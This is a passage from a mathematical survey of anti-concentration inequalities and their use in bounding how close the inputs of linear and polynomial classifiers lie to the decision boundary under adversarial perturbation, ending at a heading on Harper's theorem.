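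Equality holds for w = (1, 1)/√2, with any further weights equal to zero, and b = 0. The two signs cancel half the time, and otherwise S is √2 or −√2, so the mean of |S| is 0.707. *Stability of Szarek's inequality with best constant* (Xie, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much the mean rises as the weights move away from this pair. If d is the Euclidean distance from the absolute values of the weights, sorted in decreasing order, to (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, then E|S| is at least 0.707 + 0.056d. The constant multiplying d is exactly (2 − √2)^(3/2)/8 and is the best possible. Four equal weights attain this bound, with a mean of 3/4.

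For weights spread over many coordinates, an older bound due to Uffe Haagerup is better. In the form that Xie gives, it is

E|S| ≥ F(1/Σwᵢ⁴), where F(s) = 2Γ((s + 1)/2) / (√(πs)·Γ(s/2))

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. F rises from 0.707 at s = 2 towards √(2/π), the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable. For 10,000 equal weights, s is 10,000 and the bound is 0.798, which is also the exact mean.

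Many inputs can lie near the boundary even when the average distance is large. With the pair (1, 1)/√2 and b = 0, half of all inputs lie exactly on it. Applying the Paley–Zygmund inequality to |S − b| instead of its square, together with Szarek's bound for the mean, still gives P(R(x) > t) ≥ (0.707 − t)² for every w and b and every t up to 0.707. At t = 0 the right-hand side is 1/2, which the pair attains, so a better guarantee requires an assumption about the weights, naturally an upper limit on m.

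### Esseen's integral

The *characteristic function* of a random variable X is ψ(λ) = E[e^(iλX)], which records how X oscillates at each frequency λ. It is useful for sums because the characteristic function of an independent sum is the product of those of its terms. For a random sign with weight w it is cos(wλ). In 1966, Esseen published a bound on the Lévy concentration function that applies to every real random variable. As Krishnapur states it,

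Q(X, t) ≤ t ∫ |ψ(λ)| dλ, with λ running from −2π/t to 2π/t.

The proof adds a small amount of noise to X. Choose a frequency T and let V be independent of X, with density

g(v) = (T/2π)·(sin(Tv/2)/(Tv/2))².

The characteristic function of V is 1 − |λ|/T between −T and T, and zero outside. So the characteristic function of X + V is also zero outside this interval, and the Fourier inversion formula bounds the density of X + V at every point by (1/2π)∫|ψ(λ)| dλ, with the integral taken from −T to T.

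We now bound the same density from below. At a point a it equals E[g(a − X)]. Set T = π/t. Whenever X lies within t of a, the argument Tv/2 lies between −π/2 and π/2. There (sin u/u)² is at least 4/π², so g is at least 2/(π²t). The density at a is therefore at least P(|X − a| ≤ t)·2/(π²t). Combining the two estimates gives

Q(X, t) ≤ (πt/4) ∫ |ψ(λ)| dλ, with λ running from −π/t to π/t,

which is slightly stronger than the stated form.

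For our score, ψ(λ) is the product of the cosines cos(wᵢλ). Suppose t ≥ 2m. Then |wᵢλ| never exceeds π/2 within the range of integration, and for such arguments cos u ≤ e^(−u²/2). Since the squared weights add up to 1, the product is at most e^(−λ²/2), whose integral over the whole line is √(2π). So for every threshold

P(R(x) ≤ t) ≤ Q(S, t) ≤ 1.97t whenever t ≥ 2m.

With 10,000 equal weights, m is 0.01, and at most 20% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary. Unlike Erdős's theorem, this bound allows arbitrarily small weights. The bound can fail without the condition t ≥ 2m, because a sum of signs may take a single value with probability of order m. In 1977 Gábor Halász used a similar Fourier argument to exploit arithmetic relations among the weights.

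The constant 1.97 is about two and a half times the 0.80 found for Gaussian inputs. We have to compare S with a normal variable directly to get close to 0.80 for random signs.

### The normal approximation

Andrew Berry in 1941 and Esseen in 1942 independently bounded the error in the central limit theorem. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent with mean 0, variances σᵢ² and finite third absolute moments βᵢ = E|Xᵢ|³, and let σ² be the sum of the variances. Write Φ for the standard normal distribution function. Then for every real s,

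|P(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≤ σs) − Φ(s)| ≤ C Σβᵢ/σ³,

where C is an absolute constant. The terms need not have the same distribution.

The proof again uses characteristic functions and added noise. When the sum is scaled to variance 1, its characteristic function is close to e^(−λ²/2) at moderate frequencies, because the Taylor expansion of each factor matches that of the corresponding normal factor up to an error controlled by βᵢ. Adding noise of size about 1/T removes all frequencies above T, and correcting for it adds an error of order 1/T. The approximation is good enough up to frequencies of order σ³/Σβᵢ, so choosing T of that order gives the theorem.

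Esseen's first value for C was 7.59. In 2009 Tyurin reduced it to 0.5606 for terms that need not be identically distributed. *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (Shevtsova, 2013) lowered this to 0.5583, the best value now known, and obtained 0.4690 for identically distributed terms. Esseen showed that no constant below 0.4097 can work, even for identically distributed terms. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proved that 0.4097 suffices for such terms once n exceeds roughly 2·exp(10¹⁷). Whether it suffices for every n is open.

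For a weighted sum of signs with ‖w‖₂ = 1, σ is 1 and βᵢ is |wᵢ|³. The sum of the βᵢ is at most m, because Σ|wᵢ|³ ≤ mΣwᵢ². The probability of an interval is the difference between two values of the distribution function, each with an error of at most Cm. With the bound t√(2/π) from the Gaussian case, this gives, for every b,

P(R(x) ≤ t) ≤ t√(2/π) + 2Cm ≈ 0.798t + 1.12m.

The triangle estimate then bounds the average. The triangle now has height 1 − 2Cm, and if this is positive, its area gives

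E[R(x)] ≥ 0.627(1 − 2Cm)².

For 10,000 equal weights and C = 0.5583, 2Cm is 0.011 and the average distance is at least 0.613. Szarek's inequality gives 0.707 under weaker conditions, while this version of the Berry–Esseen argument cannot give a bound above 0.627. If we use the whole normal curve instead of its peak and integrate P(|Z| > t) − 2Cm for as long as it is positive, where Z is a standard normal variable, the bound rises to about 0.766, compared with the exact value of 0.798.

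The Berry–Esseen theorem gives a much tighter bound on the share of easily perturbed inputs. With the same 10,000 equal weights, it implies that at most 9.1% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, whatever the threshold. Szarek's inequality, even combined with Paley–Zygmund, only limits this share to 63%. The exact share for b = 0 is 8.8%. At least 95% of inputs are more than 0.048 away from the boundary.

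Esseen's original value of C, 7.59, would have given an error term of 0.15 instead of 0.011, which is too large for any statement about 95% of inputs. *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2018) cites a proof by Lutz Mattner that C can be 1/√(2π), about 0.399, for identical symmetric two-point variables. This covers the case of equal weights and lowers the 9.1% to 8.8%. Doubling C to pass from the distribution function to an interval loses little asymptotically. According to *An optimal Berry-Esseen type theorem for integrals of smooth functions* (2017), the asymptotically best constant for arbitrary intervals is √(2/π), about 0.798, compared with twice 0.4097, or 0.819.

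Unequal weights weaken the bound only slightly as long as none dominates. An example is the weights 1, 2, 3, …, 10,000, for which Erdős's theorem required a careful choice of unit. When the weights are scaled together to length 1, the largest is 0.017 and their cubes sum to 0.013, so the share of inputs within t of the boundary is at most 0.798t + 0.015. Ten flips move the scaled score by at most 0.35, so at least 70% of inputs need more than 10 flips. The best unit we tried with Erdős's theorem guaranteed only 54%.

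### Two equal weights

The weights (1, 1)/√2 are the hardest case for both theorems. When b = 0, Szarek's inequality gives the exact average distance, 0.707, but it doesn't show that half of the inputs lie on the boundary. The Berry–Esseen theorem does bound that fraction, but very loosely. Here m is 0.707 and 2Cm is 0.79, so the upper bound is 79%, and the theorem's lower bound for the average distance falls to 0.028.

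A similar problem remains if the classifier gives small weights to many other coordinates. Suppose two weights equal 0.7 and 9,998 equal weights supply the remaining 2% of the squared length. For half the inputs, the two large terms cancel and the score is approximately normal with standard deviation 0.14. For the other half, the score is usually close to 1.4 or −1.4. The average distance from the boundary is about 0.76, close to its value for 10,000 equal weights. But about a quarter of all inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 9% for equal weights.

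Cancellation on this scale depends on each coordinate having only two values. Suppose instead that every coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel in a random grey image. Its variance is 1/12 and its third absolute central moment is 1/32, so the Berry–Esseen theorem gives

P(R(x) ≤ t) ≤ 2.76t + 1.45m.

For 10,000 equal weights, at most 4.2% of random images lie within 0.01 of the boundary.

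A geometric theorem removes the term in m altogether. In 1986 Keith Ball proved that no slice through the centre of an n-dimensional cube of side 1 by a flat surface of dimension n − 1 has a volume greater than √2. As Tang and Tkocz explain, this is equivalent to a statement about sums of independent uniform variables. The volume of the slice perpendicular to w is the density of w·x at its mean, and for uniform coordinates the density is highest there. So for every w of length 1 and every b

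P(R(x) ≤ t) ≤ 2√2·t ≈ 2.83t,

and the average distance is at least 1/(4√2), or 0.177. The worst weights are again (1, 1)/√2, but now only 2.8% of inputs lie within 0.01 of the boundary.

### Coordinates without moments

All these bounds for sums require a specific distribution or finite moments. The Kolmogorov–Rogozin inequality requires neither. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be any independent real variables with sum S, and choose numbers tᵢ between 0 and t. In Krishnapur's version,

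Q(S, t) ≤ 100t / √(Σ tᵢ²(1 − Q(Xᵢ, tᵢ))).

1 − Q(Xᵢ, tᵢ) is the probability that Xᵢ falls outside its most likely window of half-width tᵢ. Raising tᵢ increases the factor tᵢ² but lowers this probability, so the largest permitted tᵢ is not always the best choice. The denominator is at most t√n, so the bound can't fall below order 1/√n, even when the sum is far more spread out than that.

Kolmogorov proved a version with extra logarithmic factors, which B. A. Rogozin removed in 1961. Kolmogorov's idea was to treat each random variable as a fair coin toss between two values. Let T(u) be the quantile function of Xᵢ, so T(0.5) is its median and T(0.9) its 90th percentile. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, then T(U) and T(1 − U) both have the distribution of Xᵢ, so choosing between them with a fair coin gives a value with the same distribution.

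Once we know the two candidates for every coordinate, only the coin tosses remain random. Each Xᵢ is then the midpoint of its two candidates plus or minus half the gap between them, so S is a constant plus a weighted sum of random signs, and Erdős's theorem applies.

We still need to know how many weights are large. The gap between T(U) and T(1 − U) widens as U moves away from 1/2, so the values of U for which half the gap is at most tᵢ form an interval around 1/2. The corresponding values of Xᵢ all lie in one window of half-width tᵢ, so the interval has length at most Q(Xᵢ, tᵢ). Half the gap therefore exceeds tᵢ with probability at least 1 − Q(Xᵢ, tᵢ).

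For example, let the 10,000 coordinates of x be independent standard Cauchy variables, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean or variance. Each lies between −1 and 1 with probability 1/2, and no other window of length 2 is more likely. Let every weight be 0.01, and multiply the score by 100 to make it the sum of the coordinates. About half of the half-gaps then exceed 1, and the chance that fewer than 4,700 do is negligible. An input within 0.05 of the boundary has a sum within 5 of the rescaled threshold. Erdős's theorem bounds the probability of this by 6 × 0.0116, so at most 7% of inputs lie within 0.05 of the boundary.

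The general formula gives no information in the same example, because its factor of 100 makes the right-hand side greater than 1. Even the 7% bound is far above the true share, which is only 0.03% when b = 0, because the sum of 10,000 standard Cauchy variables has the distribution of one such variable multiplied by 10,000. But the calculation used only the independence of the coordinates and the fact that none falls in any window of half-width 1 more than half the time, so the 7% bound holds for all inputs with those two properties.

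The table lists the forms used here. Its last column assumes ‖w‖₂ = 1 and, unless it names another distribution, random signs.

| Inequality | Hypotheses | Bound | Statement about R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paley–Zygmund | Z ≥ 0, positive mean, finite second moment, 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1 | P(Z > θE[Z]) ≥ (1 − θ)²E[Z]²/E[Z²] | P(R > t) ≥ (1 − t²)²/3 for t ≤ 1 |
| Khinchin–Szarek | Weighted sum of random signs | The mean absolute value of w·x is at least ‖w‖₂/√2 | E[R] ≥ 0.707 |
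| Esseen | Any real X with characteristic function ψ | Q(X, t) is at most t times the integral of the absolute value of ψ from −2π/t to 2π/t | P(R ≤ t) ≤ 1.97t for t ≥ 2m |
| Berry–Esseen | Independent terms with mean 0, positive total variance and finite third absolute moments | The scaled sum's distribution function differs from Φ by at most 0.5583·Σβᵢ/σ³ | P(R ≤ t) ≤ 0.798t + 1.12m, and E[R] ≥ 0.627(1 − 1.12m)² if 1.12m < 1 |
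| Ball | Independent coordinates, uniform between 0 and 1 | The density of w·x is at most √2 if ‖w‖₂ = 1 | P(R ≤ t) ≤ 2.83t for uniform coordinates |
| Kolmogorov–Rogozin | Independent terms, no moments needed, 0 < tᵢ < t | Q(S, t) ≤ 100t/√(Σtᵢ²(1 − Q(Xᵢ, tᵢ))) | P(R ≤ t) ≤ 142t for t > 1/√n, if the weights are equal and every Q(xᵢ, 1) ≤ 1/2 |

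## Finer bounds for special weights and for polynomials, 1965 to the present

Erdős's theorem implies that no value of a weighted sum of n random signs has probability above about 0.80/√n, a bound that equal weights attain. For most other weights the maximum probability is far lower and depends on arithmetic relations among the weights. Mathematicians have studied this dependence since 1965. In the 1990s they also began to replace the weighted sum with a polynomial, which allows the decision boundary to curve. The arithmetic of the weights has little effect on R(x), but the degree of a polynomial score can have a large effect.

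### Distinct weights

Let S = a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ be a sum of random signs with integer weights, and write ρ for Q(S, 0), the probability of its most likely value. Erdős and Leo Moser showed that ρ is at most of order (log n)/n^(3/2) if the weights are all different. András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi removed the logarithm in 1965. Richard Stanley later proved that, for odd n, distinct weights give the largest ρ when they are the consecutive integers centred on zero. Nguyen and Vu (2010), in *Optimal inverse Littlewood-Offord theorems*, recount this history and report that ρ is then close to √(24/π)/n^(3/2), or about 2.76/n^(3/2).

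The exponent 3/2 comes from the variance, which is about n³/3 for weights 1, 2, …, n, so the sum spreads over a range of order n^(3/2). For n = 10,000, the sum's most likely value has a probability of about 1.4 in a million, compared with 0.8% for equal weights.

Halász's theorem of 1977 covers many more cases. For a fixed whole number l, let N_l be the number of ways to choose two ordered lists of l indices whose weights have the same sum. Then ρ is at most of order N_l/n^(2l + 1/2). For l = 1, N₁ is the number of ordered pairs of equal weights, which is n² if all the weights are equal and n if they are all different. This gives the orders 1/√n and 1/n^(3/2) again. If, in addition, no two different pairs of weights have the same sum, then N₂ is 2n² − n, and ρ is at most of order 1/n^(5/2).

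### Inverse theorems

Terence Tao and Van Vu studied the inverse question of what the weights must look like if ρ is large. Their answer uses *generalized arithmetic progressions*. A progression of rank r consists of all numbers of the form a₀ + x₁g₁ + … + x_rg_r, where a₀ and the steps g₁, …, g_r are fixed and each xᵢ runs over a range of consecutive integers. For example, the numbers x + 1000y, with x and y between −10 and 10, form a progression of rank 2 with 441 members.

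If all the weights lie in a progression of this kind, centred on zero and with N members, then S usually stays in a progression with the same steps and ranges only about √n times as long, because the random signs partly cancel. That larger progression has about n^(r/2)·N members, so at least one of them has probability at least of order 1/(n^(r/2)·N).

Tao and Vu, in *Inverse Littlewood–Offord theorems and the condition number of random discrete matrices*, proved that ρ is large essentially only when most of the weights lie in a small progression, and used this to bound how close a random matrix of signs comes to being singular. Nguyen and Vu found the best possible bound on the progression's size. If ρ is at least n^(−C) for a fixed C, then all but a small fixed share of the weights lie in a progression of bounded rank r with at most of order 1/(ρ·n^(r/2)) members. Some exceptions are unavoidable,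 because adding k arbitrary weights to a sum divides ρ by at most 2^k.

The Sárközy–Szemerédi theorem follows by contradiction. If n different weights had ρ = K/n^(3/2) for a very large K, at least 90% of them would lie in a progression with at most of order n^((3 − r)/2)/K members. Since r is at least 1, this is at most of order n/K, which is too few to contain 0.9n different numbers.

### The least common denominator

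In 2008 Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin published a bound for short intervals instead of single values. It depends on how far we must stretch the weight vector before all its coordinates are close to integers. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2024), in *On the resilience of the quadratic Littlewood-Offord problem*, call the bound highly influential.

For weights scaled so that ‖w‖₂ = 1 and constants 0 < γ < 1 and α > 0, one common version of the *least common denominator* D(w) is the infimum of all θ > 0 for which the Euclidean distance from θw to the nearest integer vector is less than both γθ and α. The bound γθ rules out small values of θ, for which θw is close to the zero vector only because it is short.

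Let w = (3, 4)/5, γ = 1/2 and α = 0.1. The vector θw equals (3, 4) when θ = 5. An integer point (a, b) is |3b − 4a|/5 away from the line through the origin and (3, 4), so any integer point off the line is at least 0.2 from it, which is more than α. The zero vector is also ruled out, because its distance from θw is θ, which is more than γθ. The first integer point that θw gets close enough to is therefore (3, 4), and θw comes within 0.1 of it as θ passes 4.9. So D(w) is 4.9, slightly less than 5, the ordinary common denominator of 3/5 and 4/5.

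We can now bound the characteristic function ψ of the score. For any real u, |cos(πu)| is at most e^(−2z²), where z is the distance from u to the nearest integer. Multiplying these factors for all the weights gives |ψ(πθ)| ≤ e^(−2z²), where z is now the distance from θw to the nearest integer vector. For θ below D(w), this distance is at least γθ or at least α, so |ψ(πθ)| ≤ e^(−2γ²θ²) + e^(−2α²). Putting this into Esseen's integral gives

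Q(S, t) ≤ 3.1t/γ + 5e^(−2α²) whenever t ≥ 1/D(w).

Rudelson and Vershynin's theorem has the same form and also covers variables other than random signs.

As a larger example, let 5,000 weights be proportional to 10 and 5,000 to 11, and take γ = 1 and α = 3. The vector (10, …, 10, 11, …, 11) has length 1,051. The same calculation as before shows that θw stays more than 4.7 away from every integer vector except multiples of this one, so D(w) is about 1,048. An interval of half-width 1/1,048 has probability at most 0.3%. With 10,000 equal weights, D(w) is only 97, and a single value can have probability 0.8%.

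### Why the adversary hardly notices

These improvements can be very large even when R(x) does not change. In a majority vote among 10,001 voters, every possible score is odd, so it is at least 1 away from zero. Adding a different random amount smaller than 1/10,001, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each weight moves every score by less than 1. Every label therefore stays the same, and so does R(x) in Hamming distance for every input. But the 2^10,001 possible scores are now all different with probability 1, and ρ falls from 0.8% to 2^(−10,001).

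The next table compares three classifiers with n = 10,000 and threshold 0. Its last column uses a normal approximation for the two classifiers with unequal weights.

| Weights | Probability of the most likely score | Inputs whose label 10 flips can change |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.80% | 16.6% |
| Half 10, half 11 | 0.076% | 16.7% |
| 1, 2, …, 10,000 | 0.00014% | 27% |

With weights 1 to 10,000, the most likely score is nearly 6,000 times less probable than with equal weights, yet more inputs are easy to change. Ten flips can move the score by about twenty times the largest weight, and at that distance the spacing between possible scores makes no difference.

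For any weights of total length 1 and any t up to 1, Q(S, t) is at least t/4, whatever the arithmetic of the weights. Chebyshev's inequality puts S between −2 and 2 with probability at least 3/4, and fewer than 3/t intervals of half-width t cover this range, so one of them has probability at least t/4. The Berry–Esseen theorem already gives an upper bound of 0.798t + 1.12m, where m is the largest absolute weight. Arithmetic can reduce the second term, but that term is important only when the adversary can move the score by no more than about one weight, or when it has to reach one exact score, as in the resilience problem of Bandeira, Ferber and Kwan.

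### Polynomials of Gaussian inputs

A polynomial score can separate the inputs inside a sphere from those outside it, which no linear classifier can do. Baldi and Vershynin describe such scores as a natural extension of the simplified neuron that increases its computing power and represents interactions between its inputs.

Anthony Carbery and James Wright proved the main anti-concentration inequality for polynomials in 2001. Let p be a polynomial of degree d, and suppose that p(x) has variance at least 1. As *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025) states the result, for every real b and every ε > 0

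P(|p(x) − b| ≤ ε) ≤ C·d·ε^(1/d),

where C is an absolute constant. The inputs must have a *log-concave* distribution, which means that the logarithm of their density is a concave function. Gaussian inputs qualify, and so do inputs uniform on a cube. The number of coordinates does not appear in the bound. *Anti-concentration of polynomials* (2026) also credits related work by Bourgain and by Nazarov, Sodin and Volberg.

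The polynomial x₁^d shows why the exponent must be 1/d. It is within ε of zero when |x₁| ≤ ε^(1/d). For a Gaussian input and small ε, this happens with probability about 0.8ε^(1/d). When d = 10, about 8% of Gaussian inputs have a score within 10^(−10) of zero.

*On the Lévy concentration function of Gaussian quadratic forms* (2026) points out that the generality of Carbery and Wright's inequality can make it suboptimal in simple cases. For example, the quadratic score (x₁² + … + xₙ² − n)/√(2n) has variance 1 and is nearly normal for large n, so it falls within ε of any given value with probability at most about 0.8ε, while the inequality gives a bound of order √ε.

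### A distance bound for quadratic scores

For a linear score, a bound on Q directly gives a bound on R(x) because the slope is the same everywhere. The slope of a polynomial varies and usually has no upper limit, so we also have to show that it is rarely large. We derived the bounds on R(x) below from standard inequalities rather than quoting them from a published theorem.

Let x be a standard Gaussian vector and let p be a quadratic polynomial for which p(x) has variance 1. We measure perturbations in the 2-norm. Rotating the coordinates changes neither the distribution of x nor the length of a perturbation, so we may assume that

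p(x) = Σ(λᵢxᵢ² + cᵢxᵢ) + a constant, with L + Σcᵢ² = 1, where L = 2Σλᵢ².

We first find an explicit constant for the Carbery–Wright inequality. The characteristic function ψ of p(x) is a product over the coordinates. The factor for coordinate i has absolute value (1 + 4λᵢ²u²)^(−1/4)·exp(−cᵢ²u²/(2 + 8λᵢ²u²)). The product of the terms 1 + 4λᵢ²u² is at least 1 + 2Lu², and no single one of them exceeds 1 + 2Lu². Therefore

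|ψ(u)| ≤ (1 + 2Lu²)^(−1/4)·e^(−y/4), where y = 2(1 − L)u²/(1 + 2Lu²).

Since e^y ≥ 1 + y, the right-hand side is at most ((1 + 2Lu²)(1 + y))^(−1/4), which equals (1 + 2u²)^(−1/4). So the worst case is the same for every quadratic polynomial.

To turn this into a bound on probabilities, we use the same idea as in Esseen's proof but with Gaussian noise, which gives

P(|p(x) − b| ≤ ε) ≤ e^(1/4)·(ε/√π)·∫ |ψ(u)|·e^(−ε²u²) du ≤ 2.21√ε.

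The score x₁²/√2 shows that the constant cannot be smaller than 1.34.

The next step is to bound how much a perturbation δ of length r can change the score. Let G be the length of the gradient of p at x. The score changes by the dot product of the gradient and δ, plus Σλᵢδᵢ². Each |λᵢ| is at most 1/√2, so the change is at most Gr + 0.71r². The gradient has coordinates 2λᵢxᵢ + cᵢ, so the mean of G² is Σ(4λᵢ² + cᵢ²) = 1 + L, which is at most 2. By Markov's inequality applied to G², G exceeds any s > 0 with probability at most 2/s².

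If R(x) ≤ r, then either G exceeds s or the score is within sr + 0.71r² of the threshold. Hence

P(R(x) ≤ r) ≤ 2/s² + 2.21√(sr + 0.71r²).

A large s makes the first term small but widens the interval in the second. The best choice is close to s = 1.67/r^(1/5), and it gives, for every threshold b and every r > 0,

P(R(x) ≤ r) ≤ 3.6·r^(2/5).

So at least half of all inputs are more than 0.007 away from the boundary, and at least 95% are more than 0.00002 away. The bound does not depend on the dimension, but these distances are tiny. The corresponding distances for a linear classifier with threshold 0 are 0.67 and 0.063.

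Part of the loss comes from Markov's inequality. G is the length of a Gaussian vector and very rarely exceeds a few times its typical size. If we use that fact instead of Markov's inequality, the exponent rises from 2/5 to almost 1/2, and the distance for 95% of inputs roughly triples to 0.00006.

The rest of the loss comes from treating the score and the gradient separately. For example, the score x₁²/√2 with threshold 0 has the flat boundary x₁ = 0, so R(x) is |x₁|, and only 0.08% of inputs lie within 0.001 of the boundary. Our bound for the same distance is 23%. Many scores are close to the threshold, but only because the gradient is close to zero there, so small perturbations barely change those scores. Our bound is much larger than the true probability because its derivation allows for a steep gradient at the inputs whose scores lie near the threshold.

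### Higher degrees

We bound the derivatives of every order in the same way for a polynomial p of degree d and variance 1. *On Learning Parallel Pancakes with Mostly Uniform Weights* (2025) recalls the normalized Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, …, which form an orthonormal basis for functions of a Gaussian variable. The derivative of h_j is √j·h_(j−1). When we expand p in products of these polynomials and differentiate k times, the mean square of each component therefore grows by a factor of at most d^k, so the array of all k-th derivatives has a root mean square size of at most d^(k/2).

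By Taylor's formula, the largest change in the score within distance r of x has a root mean square of at most the sum of (r√d)^k/k! over k = 1, …, d. For r ≤ 1/√d this sum is at most 2r√d. Markov's inequality, applied to the square of the change, shows that the change exceeds 2sr√d with probability at most 1/s². With the Carbery–Wright inequality for the score itself,

P(R(x) ≤ r) ≤ 1/s² + C·d·(2sr√d)^(1/d).

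Choosing s = r^(−1/(2d + 1)) makes both terms shrink at the same rate, and the result is

P(R(x) ≤ r) ≤ (1 + 2Cd)·r^(2/(2d + 1)).

The exponent is 2/5 for quadratic scores, 2/7 for cubic scores and 2/21 for scores of degree 10. At degree 10, the guaranteed distance for 95% of inputs would be about 2 × 10^(−14) even if the factor in front were only 1.

Actual robustness can also fall as the degree rises, though far less steeply than this bound. For example, a polynomial of degree 41 in x₁ alone can have roots at −2, −1.9, −1.8, …, 2. The label changes at every root, so 95% of Gaussian inputs lie within 0.05 of the boundary. With d evenly spaced roots in the same range, the typical distance to the boundary is of order 1/d, so no guarantee for all polynomials of degree d can be better than that.

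### Polynomials of random signs

If the inputs are random signs, we can assume that no variable occurs twice in the same monomial, because the square of a sign is 1. But low degree and a large number of variables no longer ensure anti-concentration. *Resolution of the quadratic Littlewood–Offord problem* (Kwan and Sauermann, 2023) gives the example (1 + x₁)(x₁ + … + xₙ), which contains every variable and is zero whenever x₁ = −1.

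Raghu Meka, Oanh Nguyen and Vu excluded such cases in *Anti-concentration for polynomials of independent random variables* (2015). Suppose that a polynomial F of degree d contains r monomials of degree d that have no variables in common, each with a coefficient of at least 1 in absolute value. Then, for every b,

P(|F(x) − b| ≤ 1) ≤ (log r)^c/√r,

where c depends only on d. In the example of Kwan and Sauermann, every quadratic monomial contains x₁, so r is 1 and the theorem gives no information.

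The factor 1/√n is needed at every degree d, because for even n, (x₁ + … + xₙ)^d is zero exactly when half the signs are positive, which has probability about 0.80/√n. This rate is consistent with Carbery and Wright's bound. A typical polynomial of degree d with coefficients of order 1 has a standard deviation of order n^(d/2), so an interval of length 1 corresponds to ε = n^(−d/2) after scaling, and the ε^(1/d) in their bound is 1/√n.

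Removing the logarithm took much longer than in the linear case. Erdős's argument works only if every flip from −1 to +1 moves the score in a known direction, and in a quadratic polynomial the direction depends on the other signs. In 2005 Costello, Tao and Vu obtained a bound of order n^(−1/8) for quadratic polynomials in which a fixed share of all coefficients is nonzero. They used *decoupling*, which Costello and Vu later refined. The method splits the coordinates into two groups and redraws the signs in the first group. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared probability that the polynomial equals b is at most the probability that it equals b both before and after the redraw. Subtracting the two equations leaves one that is linear in the signs of the second group. The linear theorem then gives a bound of order 1/√n, which taking the square root weakens to n^(−1/4).

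In *Combinatorial anti-concentration inequalities, with applications* (2019), Fox, Kwan and Sauermann removed the logarithm from the bound for polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. Kwan and Sauermann then settled the quadratic case by applying decoupling repeatedly while avoiding the square-root loss. They proved that if fixing fewer than m variables never determines the value of a quadratic polynomial, then the polynomial takes any single value with probability at most C/√m.

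The result for every fixed degree followed in October 2026, in Grebennikov's *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* (2026). He verified and rewrote the proof, which GPT-6 Pro found. Under the same assumptions as Meka, Nguyen and Vu, the probability is at most C·2^d·√d/√r, and some exponential dependence on d is unavoidable.

The proof uses the function f = 1/(1 + F²), which is close to 1 where F is close to zero and at most 1/2 where |F| ≥ 1. The *total influence* of f is the sum, over all coordinates, of the mean squared change in f when that coordinate flips. Because f is a ratio of two polynomials of low degree, its total influence is at most of order d√n. If all variables outside one of the r disjoint monomials are held fixed, some choice of that monomial's d signs makes |F| at least 1, since its coefficient is at least 1. So whenever F is near zero, f must vary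 within this block of d variables, and the block contributes to the total influence. If F were near zero too often, the contributions of the r blocks would together exceed the bound on total influence.

Many polynomials take any single value with probability much smaller than 1/√n. Costello conjectured that for a polynomial of degree d this probability is at most about n^(−d/2), unless the polynomial is close to a product of polynomials of lower degree. Jin, Kwan and colleagues (2025), in *Algebraic aspects of the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem*, disprove this for d ≥ 3. Their counterexample is the difference of two products of d sums each, with no variables in common, which equals zero with probability at least of order 1/n. They also prove a bound close to the conjectured 1/n for quadratic polynomials whose quadratic part is far from any form of low rank.

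None of these bounds for single values guarantees robustness. The quadratic score x₁(x₂ + … + xₙ) is a counterexample. Fixing fewer than n − 1 of its variables never determines its value, so Kwan and Sauermann's theorem applies with m = n − 1, and at most a share of order 1/√n of inputs lie on the boundary b = 0. But for every input off the boundary, flipping x₁ alone reverses the sign of the score and changes the label. This happens however large the score is, because the flip moves it by twice its absolute value. To bound R(x), we also need to limit how much each coordinate can contribute, as Aigner-Horev and colleagues do when they study the resilience of polynomials.

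In 1994 Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial conjectured a limit on the average number of coordinates whose individual flips change the label of a degree-d polynomial classifier on n coordinates. Their exact formula was false, but Grebennikov reports that OpenAI has released a proof of a bound of order d√n in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), whose manuscripts are at different stages of verification. If the proof is correct, flipping one randomly chosen coordinate of a random input changes the label with probability at most of order d/√n. The score x₁(x₂ + … + xₙ) is consistent with this bound because a random flip rarely selects x₁, although an adversary can always choose it.

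### Parity

The *parity* classifier on sign vectors has the score x₁x₂…xₙ and threshold 0. Its label depends on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd, so flipping any coordinate changes the label. R(x) is therefore 1 for every input, even though the score has variance 1 and is always at distance 1 from the threshold.

Bounds for a fixed degree do not cover parity, because no polynomial of degree less than n has the same sign as parity on every input. If p were such a polynomial, p(x)·x₁x₂…xₙ would be positive for every x, so its average would be positive too. But after we replace every squared sign in p by 1, this average equals the coefficient of x₁x₂…xₙ, which is zero because p has degree less than n. Baldi and Vershynin note that every two-label classifier on sign vectors is the sign of some polynomial of degree at most n. A useful lower bound on R(x) for all degrees would therefore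 have to hold for parity too, which is impossible.

Even a low-degree score can have this problem. The quadratic score x₁x₂ is parity on two coordinates, so flipping either one always changes its label. The theorem of Meka, Nguyen and Vu requires many disjoint monomials of the highest degree, and both scores have only one.

Alexander Razborov and Emanuele Viola proved that, for large enough n, a polynomial of degree at most (1/2)·log₂ log₂ n equals the parity function x₁x₂…xₙ on at most half of all sign vectors. A constant polynomial attains this bound. Grebennikov extended the bound to degree c·log₂ n for any fixed c below 1/2.

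The score x₁x₂…xₙ is zero when any coordinate is zero, so the distance from x to the boundary is exactly the smallest |xᵢ|. For Gaussian inputs, the mean distance is about 1.25/n, or 0.000125 for 10,000 coordinates. A linear classifier with threshold 0 has a mean distance of 0.80 on the same inputs.

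## The upper limit on robustness, 1966 to 2018

An adversary needs one flip to change the parity of 10,000 random bits and about 40, on average, to change their majority vote. Lawrence Harper published a theorem in 1966 which implies that if a classifier gives each label to half the inputs, fooling it can't take hundreds of flips on average, however elaborate the classifier is. Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same mathematics about fifty years later, while trying to explain why trained networks are so easy to fool.

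### Harper's theorem

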